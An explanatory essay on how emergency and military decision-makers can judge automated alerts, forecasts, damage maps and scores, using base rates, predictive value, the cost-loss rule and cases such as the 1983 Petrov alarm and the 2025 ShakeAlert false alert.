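# Human responsibility and the reading of AI-generated data in crisis decisions

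## What automated data reaches people in a crisis

People who respond to floods, fires, medical emergencies and armed attacks increasingly use software to learn of events or judge them. Automated output is anything software produces for a decision-maker, such as an alert, forecast, map, score, summary or recommendation. A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who formally makes the decision. These systems raise the practical question of how far the person can rely on the output in the time available, and the moral question of whether that person remains responsible for the decision.

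A duty officer in a county emergency office might be alone on the night shift when a red banner on her screen warns of flooding at a riverside campsite within ninety minutes. She cannot see the river, and she has two minutes to decide whether to call the fire chief, who can send crews to wake the campers. Working alone is not unusual. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), written for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, cites figures showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee.

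### From the sensor to the telephone

The chain behind the banner starts with an upstream gauge that measures the water level at one bridge. Nobody has measured the side stream that joins the river below the bridge, or counted the tents. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, describes many crisis data as proxies for what responders need to know. A satellite image can show how far floodwater extends, but not how many people it has cut off from safe drinking water. Drone footage can show the size of a wildfire, but not how much fine dust people in the next town are breathing. A chain can also start with a person's report, which has gaps too because callers describe only what they notice.

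A model then turns the reading into an estimate of something nobody has measured, here the water level at the campsite in ninety minutes. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, reserve the term "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data and use "automation" for fixed procedures with no learned part, though they concede that some products mix the two. A learned estimate is limited by the model's training data, which contains few extreme events and reflects patterns that a changing climate alters. SAPEA warns that models can be overconfident just when present conditions differ from the training data, a problem known as distribution shift. If the county built an embankment last summer, a model that learned from older floods may be wrong about the campsite, and its estimate will look no different from an accurate one. Some systems also infer harm from water depth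 by combining the forecast with records of buildings and population. Old or incomplete records make the result unreliable even when the forecast is right.

Somebody also had to set the threshold, which is how high the estimate must be before the banner appears. If the county chose 25 per cent and the model puts the chance of flooding at 30 per cent, the officer sees the same banner she would see at 95 per cent. A lower threshold would give her more false alarms (alerts without a real event), and a higher one would give her more misses (real events without an alert). Unless the model separates floods from non-floods perfectly, no threshold removes both, so someone had to judge which error is worse. They did so months ago, perhaps without this campsite in mind. Once the banner has appeared, the probability of a flood also depends on how rare floods are at that spot.

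The display reduces all this to a colour and a sentence, leaving out the age of the gauge reading, the width of the estimate and the position of the threshold unless a designer chose to show them. Design can also affect judgement. In its account of software that read chest scans during the COVID-19 pandemic, SAPEA notes that colour-coding and prominent percentages could make tired or inexperienced clinicians more likely to accept a suggestion uncritically. An empty screen is even harder to interpret, because a calm river, a broken gauge and a lost connection may all look the same. Connections may well fail in a disaster, and Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a survey of the American market by the research organisation RAND, that most products stop working without one.

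The officer at the end of the chain adds what no sensor recorded: it is a holiday weekend, the campsite is full, and the access road floods first. She may also have to put the other information together herself. Officials told Greenberg and Anderson that they watch several platforms at once and copy information between them by hand because the systems cannot exchange data. The officer then phones the fire chief and passes on one sentence, which contains less information than her screen did.

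Information passes through more steps in ambulance work. In the American system that Hou and colleagues describe, a dispatcher questions the caller and enters the details in dispatch software, which sends them to a terminal in the ambulance. The crew learns more by radio and forms a picture of the scene on the way. Before they see the patient, information can be lost because of congested radio channels, the terminal's limited display, or standard protocols that fit unusual patients badly.

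### Five kinds of output

The officer's banner is an alert, a claim that something needing attention has happened or soon will. The example products that Jensen and colleagues list, but do not test or rank, include Dataminr Pulse, which scans news and social media for signs of an emerging event. It infers events from what people say about them, so a valley where nobody is posting yields no alert.

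A forecast estimates a future quantity, such as the depth of water at a given hour. Google Flood Hub, another product in the RAND survey, turns forecasts of flood depth and timing into recommendations for protective action. Fire services can buy simulations of how a blaze will spread to help decide when and where to order an evacuation. An alert has a built-in threshold, but people who receive only a forecast have to set their own.

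Classification sorts items into categories, and a map often displays the result. After a storm, software such as xView2 compares satellite images taken before and after it and assigns each building a level of damage. The images show buildings from above, so a ruined ground floor under an intact roof may not be visible. Models trained on one region, hazard or type of building also do worse on another, which SAPEA describes as well documented for satellite damage assessment.

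A score or ranking puts cases in order. Insurers and emergency offices can buy ratings of individual properties, computed from aerial photographs of the roof and surroundings. In medical dispatch, a ranking of calls can determine who gets the first ambulance. Scores look more reliable than they are because they depend heavily on the method used to compute them. SAPEA reports a comparison by Savelberg and colleagues (2025) of two ways to rank the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. An established index used weights drawn from theory, while a statistical technique derived them from the data. Both used the same datasets, yet many communes ranked among the most vulnerable by one method were among the least vulnerable by the other. An official who received only one of the rankings would have had no sign of the disagreement.

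The EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply in full, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for dispatch or triage emergency patients. That provision does not cover general tools for early warning and situational awareness unless they directly affect dispatch. The Act exempts military and national-security uses, although armed forces receive the same kinds of output. For example, a list of suspected military sites is a classification, and putting it in order of priority makes it a ranking.

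The newest kind of automated data is generated text. Assistants built into the software of emergency operations centres, such as Juvare AI Assistant, summarise status board entries, draft situation reports and answer questions in ordinary language. Readers often cannot tell which sentences in a summary are based on field reports and which the model added. SAPEA cautions that language models still produce plausible but false statements, and that some researchers expect they always will.

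### What is in use and what is on trial

Weather forecasting and satellite image analysis are the mature uses of AI in crises. According to SAPEA's review, AI forecasts match or beat those from physics-based models for some events and arrive much sooner. They work best for hazards that recur often in areas with dense sensor coverage, such as European winter storms, and are less reliable for unprecedented extremes. The review classes agentic AI, meaning systems that can make decisions autonomously, as experimental when used to support crisis decisions. Language models fall somewhere in between, since people already use them but there is little research on how they perform in crises.

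In the United States, the supply of AI products for emergency management far exceeds their use. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies that could support emergency management. A little over half are for disaster response, and only 12 per cent are for preparation. More than 40 per cent are general-purpose products not designed specifically for the field. In warning and evacuation, AI is used for detection, modelling, drafting and route-planning, while fixed rules or people still deliver the alerts, issue the orders and move the public. Most state and local offices are still at the earliest stages of adoption. The inventory relies almost entirely on public product information, much of it from the sellers, and the RAND team did not observe which tools particular offices use or how well they work, so it is good evidence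 about the market but much weaker evidence about what happens in control rooms.

For control rooms, the evidence comes from the Aspen study, in which Greenberg and Anderson drew on workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations. Aspen Digital convened the participants, so they are not a random sample. Sophisticated AI was not widespread among them. They most often mentioned using large language models, for research, notes, translation, exercise scenarios and the action plans that guide a response. One state official had cut the time needed to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration from several days to hours. An official elsewhere described dispatch software, still in development, that will automate notifications approved by a person. Some participants, or their staff, used language models through personal accounts, so a briefing may contain generated text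 without any record of it. Managers feared that less experienced colleagues would miss errors and base recommendations on them.

Hou and colleagues, who interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States, describe the integration of AI into emergency medical services as limited so far.

An office can receive AI output without buying anything labelled AI. Jensen and colleagues observe that companies are adding AI features to the mapping, notification and incident-management software that emergency managers already own. One participant in the Aspen workshops said that "AI is happening to people", who wake up to find that an update has changed their phone or office software. A duty officer may not know whether a box on her screen comes from a fixed rule or a learned model.

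### Errors in both directions

SAPEA distinguishes emergencies, which recur regularly enough for professionals to prepare a response, from crises, which severely threaten a society's values or functioning and demand action under deep uncertainty. Automated output gets harder to interpret as an emergency becomes a crisis. Rare events leave both the model and the officer few past cases to learn from. Information also goes missing where the damage is worst, since floods carry off gauges and telephone masts, and there is little time to fill the gaps.

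If the officer ignores a true warning, people may drown in their tents, but if she acts on a false one, families drive out at night on wet roads, and some may stay put next time. "I'm just constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise," a rural emergency manager told Greenberg and Anderson, whose participants feared both failing to act and taking the wrong action. The two mistakes are not always equally harmful. A doubtful heat alert can justify opening a cooling centre, because little is wasted if the alert is false, but emptying a hospital takes much stronger evidence.

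Readers of automated output make two corresponding errors. Automation bias means following an output, or the absence of one, despite contrary evidence, as when a camper rings to report water at the tents and the officer does nothing because no banner has appeared. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct output, as when she dismisses tonight's banner because the last three were false. During the pandemic, false alarms wore out trust on a large scale. SAPEA recounts that Bluetooth contact-tracing apps often produced so many false positives that people stopped using them. Those people then could not receive correct warnings from the apps either.

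The usual remedy is to keep a person in the process, which can mean either review or human oversight. A review is one person's examination of one output before anyone acts on it, such as the officer's two-minute check. Human oversight is the whole arrangement by which people monitor, question, override or stop a system, including who chose the threshold of 25 per cent, who checks afterwards for floods that raised no banner, and who may switch the system off. Engineers speak of a human "in the loop" when nothing happens without a person's approval, and "on the loop" when the system acts within set limits and a person can intervene. Approval protects people only if the approver can understand and question the advice, a condition that SAPEA takes from the literature on human control. The academies found no evidence yet on what level of control suits which task in crisis management.

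### Cause, duty, blame and liability

Suppose the officer makes the call. The campers leave, the river doesn't flood, and a car slides into a ditch on the dark road, killing the driver. Her call is one of the causes of his death, and so are the gauge, the model and the threshold. Causing a harm only means contributing to it, which a faulty sensor can do as well as a person.

A duty is something a person or body ought to do, often because of a role. The officer has a duty to weigh a credible warning and pass it on. Likewise, the county must maintain its gauges, and the software company must disclose faults it knows about. Blame depends on how someone acted, given what they could have known and done. If the warning was credible and the road seemed passable, the officer did her duty and is not to blame for the death, even though she contributed to it. Calling her morally responsible for an act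 means that it is appropriate to praise or blame her for it, and philosophers disagree about what makes that appropriate.

Liability is a legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for harm, and it can exist without moral blame. Depending on the law, the county might owe the driver's family compensation even if everyone involved acted well. A person can also be to blame when no harm results. If the officer had watched a film instead of reading the banner, she would have failed in her duty even if the river had never risen.

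These differences matter for a principle that the experts in the Aspen workshops agreed on. Greenberg and Anderson word it as "public officials retain accountability for decisions based on AI outputs". Under this principle, officials must answer for their decisions. Whether an official who had two minutes to decide and a red banner to go on is also to blame for a bad outcome depends on what she could have known and what else she could have done.

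## Judging how likely an alarm is to be true

A duty officer can know how often alerts like the current one turn out to be true. This share, called the predictive value, can differ widely from the detection rate, which is the share of real events that raise an alert. A camera may detect 95 per cent of fires even though most of its alarms are false.

### From detection rate to predictive value

Predictive value depends on the detection rate, the base rate and the false-alarm rate. The base rate is the share of cases examined by the system in which the event occurs. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-event cases that trigger an alert.

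An imaginary county monitors its forests with hilltop cameras and flame-detection software. In 100,000 camera-hours, a fire is in view during 50. The software detects the fire in 95 per cent of those hours, giving about 47 true alerts. It also raises a false alert in 0.1 per cent of the other 99,950 hours, or about 100 times. The table gives long-run averages, so some of its counts are fractions.

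| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in view | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| No fire | 100 | 99,850 | 99,950 |
| Total | 147.5 | 99,852.5 | 100,000 |

An alert is therefore true about 32 per cent of the time (47.5 out of 147.5). The software errs in only one eventless hour out of a thousand, but there are about two thousand eventless hours for every hour with a fire, so its rare mistakes outnumber the fires. In general:

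predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) / [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

The base rate changes with the season even if the camera stays the same. About 83 per cent of alerts would be true in a drought with 500 fire-hours instead of 50, but fewer than 5 per cent would be true in a wet winter with five fire-hours.

Odds make it easier to add further evidence. Before any alert, the odds of a fire in a given hour are about 1 to 2,000. An alert is 950 times as likely in an hour with a fire as in an hour without one (95 per cent against 0.1 per cent). Multiplying the odds by 950 gives about 950 to 2,000, which is the same 32 per cent probability as before. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely with or without a fire has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

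An office rarely knows all three numbers, but it can estimate predictive value directly by logging each alert and checking afterwards what happened. A short log allows only a rough estimate. If three out of ten alerts were true, the long-run share of true alerts could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

### What a second sensor adds

The county now adds an infrared sensor on each hilltop. The sensors confirm 90 per cent of the real fires that the camera detects and 5 per cent of its false alarms. That leaves about 43 true alerts and 5 false ones, so a confirmed alert is true about 90 per cent of the time. Confirmation multiplies the odds that an alert is true by 18.

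But most of the camera's false alarms may come from low sun glinting off a lake, which fools the infrared sensor too. The sensor would then confirm 80 per cent of the false alarms instead of 5. About 43 true alerts and 80 false ones would pass, so a confirmed alert would be true about 35 per cent of the time, barely more often than an alert from the camera alone. The infrared sensor would still find real fires as well as before, and the officer would see the same two icons light up. How useful a confirmation is depends on its independence, which here means how unlikely the infrared sensor is to repeat the camera's mistakes. Two screens fed by the same stale data count as one source for the same reason, since both show the same errors.

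Even when the sensors are independent, a county that sends crews only to confirmed alerts reaches about 43 of its 50 fires instead of 47. An alert that the independent sensor does not confirm is still true nearly 5 per cent of the time, almost a hundred times the base rate.

In an older study of COVID-19 outbreaks in American counties, *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, a method that combined several data sources raised 110 false alarms, while one Google search phrase alone raised 374 and another raised 479. A news story can lead people to search for a phrase when there are no new cases, but it is less likely to affect all the other sources too.

 

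Readings from a real network can share a source of error, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system operated by the United States Geological Survey (USGS), generated an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached the public through the federal wireless alert system, an app and phone operating systems. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers near the California-Nevada border. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned, a fourth was faulty, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise.

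ShakeAlert's software has safeguards against such signals, but USGS concedes that they "proved insufficient in this case". Its analysis is still preliminary. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) lists the handling of spurious readings among the issues that a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino had already revealed, although the system performed well in that event. ShakeAlert's (2025) event summary gives the Nevada magnitude as 5.9 from the initial estimate to the final one, but a steady estimate does not confirm an alarm if every update uses the same bad readings.

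People near Carson City still had good reason to believe the alert. The system's operations lead told the broadcaster KQED that the alert was the first "through and through" false delivery. A year earlier, the system had correctly estimated the size of a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake in the same region in its first message, about 16 seconds after the earthquake began, according to ShakeAlert (2024).

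Sensors can also agree on a real signal without showing what caused it. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner) describes how the Israeli warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake on 26 October 2024 and alerted more than a million people. Because an explosion does shake the ground, more seismometers might only have confirmed the shaking, and the army's schedule would have been better evidence of its cause.

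### When a doubtful alarm justifies action

Whether a 32 per cent alarm is good enough depends on what the officer would do about it. The cost-loss rule compares the two ways of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the event is real, C the cost of protection, and L the loss that protection would prevent. Protecting costs C whether or not the event is real. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. Protection is the cheaper policy when C is less than pL, or:

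p > C / L

If sending a fire crew costs $2,000 and an early arrival prevents $200,000 of damage, the crew should go whenever the probability of a fire exceeds 1 per cent. The probability after a camera alert is 32 per cent, far above that threshold. Answering all of the roughly 147 alerts would cost about $295,000 and prevent about $9.5 million of damage, even though crews would find no fire on two trips in three. The crew should go even if the infrared sensor does not confirm the fire.

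If evacuating a nearby hospital does the equivalent of $2 million of harm and prevents $4 million of harm when the alarm is true, the threshold for evacuating is 50 per cent. The camera alone doesn't meet that threshold, even with confirmation from a sensor affected by the same glare. Independent confirmation does, because it raises the probability to 90 per cent. In the meantime, the officer can wake the hospital director and call for ambulances, which does little harm and is easy to reverse.

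The decision to send a crew has to account for what else the crew could be doing, because a crew on a false call may arrive late at the next real fire. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* makes the same point about health services, where staff and laboratories assigned to one expected threat are unavailable for others.

Any useful warning system will produce some false alarms if its owners follow this rule. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* argues that protection is pointless unless it costs less than the damage it prevents, so a missed alert must always cost more than a false one. According to the paper, even users with little tolerance for false alerts should do best with a threshold well below the level of shaking that causes damage. If they set it at that level, missed alerts become the most common outcome. The Nevada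 alert was worth obeying for someone who only had to get under a table.

Irreversible attacks need a different standard from the cost-loss rule, which treats a false alarm as an expense that savings from true alarms can offset over many decisions. When the protective action is a strike, a false alarm may kill people who threatened nobody, and later successes cannot make up for their deaths. The rule also permits strikes at lower probabilities of a real threat as fear grows. If a planner values the loss prevented at ten times the harm of striking, the threshold is 10 per cent, and nine in ten strikes launched at that probability would answer a threat that did not exist.

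If the planner has set C too low, as a defender of the rule could argue, giving innocent deaths their proper weight would raise the threshold. But somebody must then choose that weight and trust the probability, often for an event so rare that it has no base rate. A safer standard requires strong evidence about the target however much is at stake. The attacker needs positive identification from sources that do not share errors, and must hold fire while doubt remains. A commander who waits may lose people to a real attack, but decisions to shelter or move them can still follow the cost-loss rule.

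### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when its computers reported an American missile launch. Four more reports followed. His centre validated satellite warnings before they went to the main warning command. Petrov judged the alarm false, and no missiles arrived. The system applied programmed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in today's sense, but its operator had to judge an automated alert in minutes.

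Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives the reasons Stanislav Petrov later offered for judging the 1983 Soviet missile alarm to be false. Mainly, he expected an American attack to begin with a barrage, so he thought a report of five missiles was much more likely to come from a malfunction than from a war. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only that year and had little record for judging its false-alarm rate.

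The remaining reason, that ground radar showed nothing, was weaker at first. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimate that radar gives up to 15 minutes of warning and satellites perhaps 30. Radar would therefore have shown nothing for roughly the first quarter of an hour even in a real attack. The lack of radar detections became evidence of a false alarm only after missiles should have risen over the horizon.

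In the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the most likely cause of the alarm was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile field in Montana. As different clouds caught the sun, the number of reported launches rose. If so, the later reports did not confirm the first, because the same glare produced them all. The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

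An American false alarm in November 1979 ended when officials consulted a source that the error had not affected. Somebody had mistakenly loaded a training tape, which simulated a massive Soviet attack, into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain control centre. Missile crews prepared to launch. Forden and colleagues recount that American leaders then checked the raw data from their warning satellites, which showed no launches.

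Petrov's later accounts limit what anyone can learn from his reasoning. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), thirty years after the alert, he said that its strength and clarity had made him suspicious. The computers rated its reliability as "highest", and it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which he doubted was possible in the circumstances. He also recalled that operators watching the American missile forces had registered nothing. Accounts of his actions also differ. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while the BBC says he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction.

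Petrov told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50 and that he was never sure. He thought it was lucky that he was on shift, because his colleagues were all professional soldiers and only he had a civilian education. The same reasoning would have been wrong during a small but real attack. A different decision might not have led to war, because command posts above his would also have assessed the warning. His judgement was reasonable given the evidence he had, but a warning system shouldn't depend on who happens to be on duty.

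### What silence is worth

Silence has a predictive value too. In the invented county, 2.5 fires go undetected in 99,852.5 silent hours, or about one in every 40,000. During a lightning storm that puts a fire in view in one camera-hour out of ten, there is an undetected fire in about one silent hour in 180. If smoke also cuts the detection rate from 95 to 30 per cent, the chance of a fire during a silent hour rises to about 7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the camera has no power.

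The absence of an alert is good evidence against an attack only if the system would have raised an alert had the attack been real. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American Trident, a missile launched from submarines. Forden and colleagues explain that Russian satellites monitoring the missile fields in the United States detected no launches, which was good evidence against an attack from land. The satellites could not reliably detect other Tridents launched from the oceans, so the absence of an alert did not provide the same assurance about submarines.

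The deadliest attack on American troops in the 2026 war with Iran followed an announcement that it was safe to leave shelter. On 1 March, the day after the war began, soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait, had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced an "all clear", and they took off their helmets. About twenty minutes later an Iranian drone came through the roof of the command post and killed six of them. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an Army report which found that neither radar nor other defences had detected the drone and that no alarm sounded. Press accounts of the report do not identify who or what prompted the all clear, so the case is not evidence that software declared the port safe.

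The drone strike that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait illustrates how an absence of detections can be weak evidence of safety. The base rate of attack was high that morning. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* relates that the Army report describes the bombardment of American bases as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. Soldiers said they had seen intelligence that placed the site on an Iranian target list. Defences intercepted most of the attacks, but a good record against most weapons is little guide to how defences perform against the kind that gets through. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* identifies the drone in this strike as a jet-powered Shahed.

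The Army concluded that it had made every effort to prevent the deaths. Soldiers told investigators and reporters that the post lacked air defences and that commanders had ignored warnings. An official told the Associated Press that the inquiry was meant to establish facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The inquiry recommended no discipline, but that does not settle whether anyone was at fault.

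An earlier drone strike, on the Tower 22 outpost in Jordan in January 2024, had also killed American soldiers without warning. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, an initial military assessment suggested that the drone had flown too low to be detected. Officials had considered the outpost relatively safe because 99 per cent of attacks by Iranian-backed groups had hit bases in Iraq and Syria. But that figure covered only past attacks, and the groups could choose to strike elsewhere.

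### Whether repeated false alarms reduce response

The cost-loss rule as stated assumes that people respond to the next alert as they did to the last. But false alarms may make people less responsive, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, and this concern is a common argument for higher thresholds. Evidence for the effect is strongest among operators who work with alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises research in which frequent false alarms lowered operators' trust, slowed their reactions and made them less likely to respond. It attributes the false alarms to designers' habit of setting thresholds very low to avoid missing anything.

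Experiments with drivers are less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, the results fitted the idea that more false alarms reduce compliance, but participants ignored the warning sounds whether reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies that found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

False alarms often have only a small or hard-to-detect effect on whether people comply with public warnings. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) reviews the dispute over this effect in weather forecasting and describes an experiment in which it was so small that the results gave no reason to expect better compliance from fewer false alarms. The review still treats the question as open, and reports an argument that the thresholds for actual weather warnings make sense only if forecasters are taking the effect into account.

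In a French flood survey reported in *VigiFlood* (2020), about 18 per cent of respondents said they became less vigilant after what they took to be a false alert, and another 15 per cent said they were never vigilant. Judging by the percentages, the sample may have been as small as 34 people, and many respondents had recently lived through floods. Some of the "false" alerts may have been true, since French authorities issue them for a whole department and a flood can hit only one valley. Even without a flood, heavy rain can saturate the soil and make the next flood more likely, which is a reason for more vigilance.

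*From fire to fault*, a conference poster by Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025), reports that an alert sent by mistake to all of Los Angeles County during the January 2025 wildfires had little effect on trust in wireless alerts. People who had received more alerts trusted the system more. Those who had to evacuate after a late alert or without any alert were the unhappiest.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. An operator can face dozens of false alarms in a shift, and answering each one interrupts other work and may add to an alarm flood, while a resident may face only one in several years. Surveys also record what people say about trust, which is weaker evidence than how they respond to the next warning. A county can reasonably worry more about its dispatchers than its residents, but it should check how both respond.

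An office that finds that false alarms weaken later responses can include this harm in the cost-loss rule. If each false alarm does future harm worth E, the probability needed to justify acting rises from C / L to (C + E) / (L + E). In the fire example, an E of $10,000 raises it from 1 per cent to nearly 6. The camera's alert, which has a 32 per cent chance of being true, still justifies sending a crew, but it no longer does if an independent infrared sensor fails to confirm it.

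Wording warnings differently may reduce that harm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* argues that compliance falls most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings. A camper told there is a one-in-three chance of flooding tonight has less reason to call the warning false if the river does not flood.

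## Checking an output against its source and the local situation

The duty officer may know from her log that one banner in three comes true, but to judge whether tonight's will, she has to check what produced it and what is happening by the river. She will save the most time by asking five questions in this order: what did a person or instrument observe, when, does the situation resemble the model's training data, what would a person on the spot see, and what does the output leave out? She can often answer the early questions at her desk in seconds, and a bad answer to one may make the rest unnecessary.

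### Observation and inference

The only observation behind the campsite banner is the water level at the upstream bridge, so the officer should find that reading first. A steady rise over several readings supports the banner, but a single jump from normal to extreme may only mean that a branch is stuck against the sensor.

Maps of storm damage contain more inference than they appear to. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2026 trial of CLARKE, software that grades damage to buildings and roads in photographs from small drones. Teams in Florida and Missouri flew drones over their own areas and joined the photographs into maps. A data manager laid building outlines from Microsoft and road lines from OpenStreetMap, a public map, over the pictures, and the model graded whatever lay beneath them. Only about 5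 per cent of the road length had any problem, mostly overhanging vegetation and construction work, but CLARKE graded 35.3 per cent as damaged. Even if it found every real problem, only about one flagged metre in seven was a true alert.

The main cause seems to have been that the road lines did not match the photographs, so the model graded the ground beside the road. Anyone who opened the photograph under a red line could have seen that the road was intact. Emergency managers can't easily make this check because they usually receive only the finished map and have no direct contact with the drone teams or the data manager.

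The check fails if nobody can produce the reading, photograph or report behind the output, or if that source concerns something else, such as posts about a flood rather than the water itself. The output is then only a tip, which can justify sending someone to look but is a poor reason to tell an ambulance crew that a road is closed.

### The age of the data

A map made minutes ago can be based on photographs from the day before. In the exercise, CLARKE took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a map, but uploading one to the data manager took about an hour, even on networks undamaged by a storm. The delay is longer after real disasters. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) write in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that decision-makers look at drone imagery at least a day after the flight, because transmission is slow and people have to sleep.

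How much the age of data matters depends on how quickly the situation can change. If a river is rising by 20 centimetres an hour, it now stands 30 centimetres above a reading from ninety minutes ago. A roof reported as collapsed will still be collapsed tomorrow, but a road reported as open may have closed. The records used to make a map also go out of date, which is harder to notice. Old building outlines omit new housing estates, for example, and an outdated record contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

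Some screens show only the time of their last refresh. If an output has no observation time, or one too old for its subject, the officer should ask for a new reading and meanwhile allow for the worst change that could have happened since.

### Distribution shift

A model can give a wrong output even from a recent and accurate observation if the case is unlike anything in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. A small calculation shows why the model's confidence may then be highest where its output is wrong.

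Suppose a very simple model judges roads only by how dark they look from above, on a scale from 0 to 100. In its training photographs, intact roads were pale concrete with values around 30, and damaged roads lay under mud and had values around 60. Training puts the dividing line halfway, at 45, and a standard formula turns the distance from that line into a probability:

probability of damage = 1 / (1 + e^(−(darkness − 45) / 5))

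A muddy road at 60 gets a 95 per cent probability of damage, while a newly tarred road at 85 gets 99.97 per cent, although the tarred road is in perfect condition and no training photograph contained one like it. The formula measures how far a case lies from the dividing line, and an unfamiliar case can lie very far from it. The model also cannot output "neither", because its probabilities for "intact" and "damaged" always add up to 100 per cent. CLARKE is far more complex, but in the exercise it also graded a clear road with a dark surface as totally damaged.

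It is hard to predict which differences will matter. CLARKE did poorly on images from the mountains of rural Pennsylvania after Hurricane Debby in 2024, probably because its training data contained no mountains. In the 2026 exercise its building grades held up in Missouri, which surprised the team. It graded about 83 per cent of the 320 buildings correctly, but only 31 of them had any damage, so marking every building "no damage" would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The result is decent evidence that the model does not report damage everywhere in new terrain, but weak evidence that it can find damage there. Manzini and colleagues say the exercise tested the workflow well but the model poorly.

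A change in the source of imagery can also cause a shift. Manzini and Gottron write in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that models trained on imagery from one source, such as satellites, fail on imagery from another, such as drones, and that emergency managers do not know which will reach them first. Similarly, SAPEA writes that a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another with different hydrology or fewer sensors.

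Insurance Business' *AI-powered catastrophe assessment tools would get a human analyst fired* quotes an industry speaker who saw a tool mark almost everything in a pre-disaster picture of a South American city as damaged. One speaker's anecdote is weak evidence, but an office can check for the same error by running a model on old pictures of its own undamaged streets, where any damage the model marks is a false positive.

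The officer should worry if the supplier cannot say where the training data came from, or if the data did not include this kind of place, hazard, building or camera. She should then go back to the photograph or the gauge and judge it without using the model's grade. She should not be reassured if the model has flagged nothing.

### What a confidence score means

Many outputs come with a percentage that looks like the chance that the output is right. Staff can read it that way only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the outputs marked "80 per cent" prove right. An office can test this from its own log. If 40 outputs had a score of 90 per cent and only 24 of them proved right, staff should read "90" as roughly 60 until they have more cases.

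A model can lose its calibration when the mix of cases changes, even if each case resembles those in its training data. In most places, disasters leave many more houses intact than ruined, so developers may even out the mix during training to give the model enough examples of damage. Manzini, Perali and Murphy did this with their five damage classes. A simpler model, trained on equal numbers of damaged and undamaged houses, might give a house an 80 per cent chance of damage, or odds of 4 to 1. Since the training odds were even, this output multiplies the odds of damage by 4. In a town where one house in ten is damaged, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the same output implies odds of 4 to 9, or about a 31 per cent chance.

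Errors outside the model do not lower its confidence score. If a road line is in the wrong place, the model can grade a strip of grass with high confidence. A high score also does not mean serious damage, since a model can be 95 per cent confident that a house has lost a few tiles. Aaron Opdyke, a World Bank disaster specialist quoted in ADF Magazine, says that AI models often present "a very definitive answer" while uncertainty remains.

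A low score can still help identify the cases that most need a person's attention, but the officer shouldn't rely on getting one for every case the model handles poorly.

### Asking someone on the spot

Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, describes a flood-risk dashboard for Bangladesh. A model compared current rainfall with the rainfall before past floods and flagged districts where the two looked similar. Discussions about preparation sometimes began several days earlier as a result. But rain gauges covered the country unevenly, old records had gaps, and the model's confidence fell when extreme weather departed from past patterns. Analysts therefore had to read the flags alongside local knowledge of the river and its seasons. Utkar works for Omdena, whose dashboard the article shows. The article gives no figures for how often the flags,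 or the people who corrected them, were right.

A storm that falls between two rain gauges doesn't appear in the data, so the district it hits stays green on the map. But a ferryman who sees brown water and floating branches at his landing knows that it has rained hard upstream. Local knowledge can also lower an estimate. An engineer may know that the first heavy rain of the season soaks into dry fields and seldom causes a flood.

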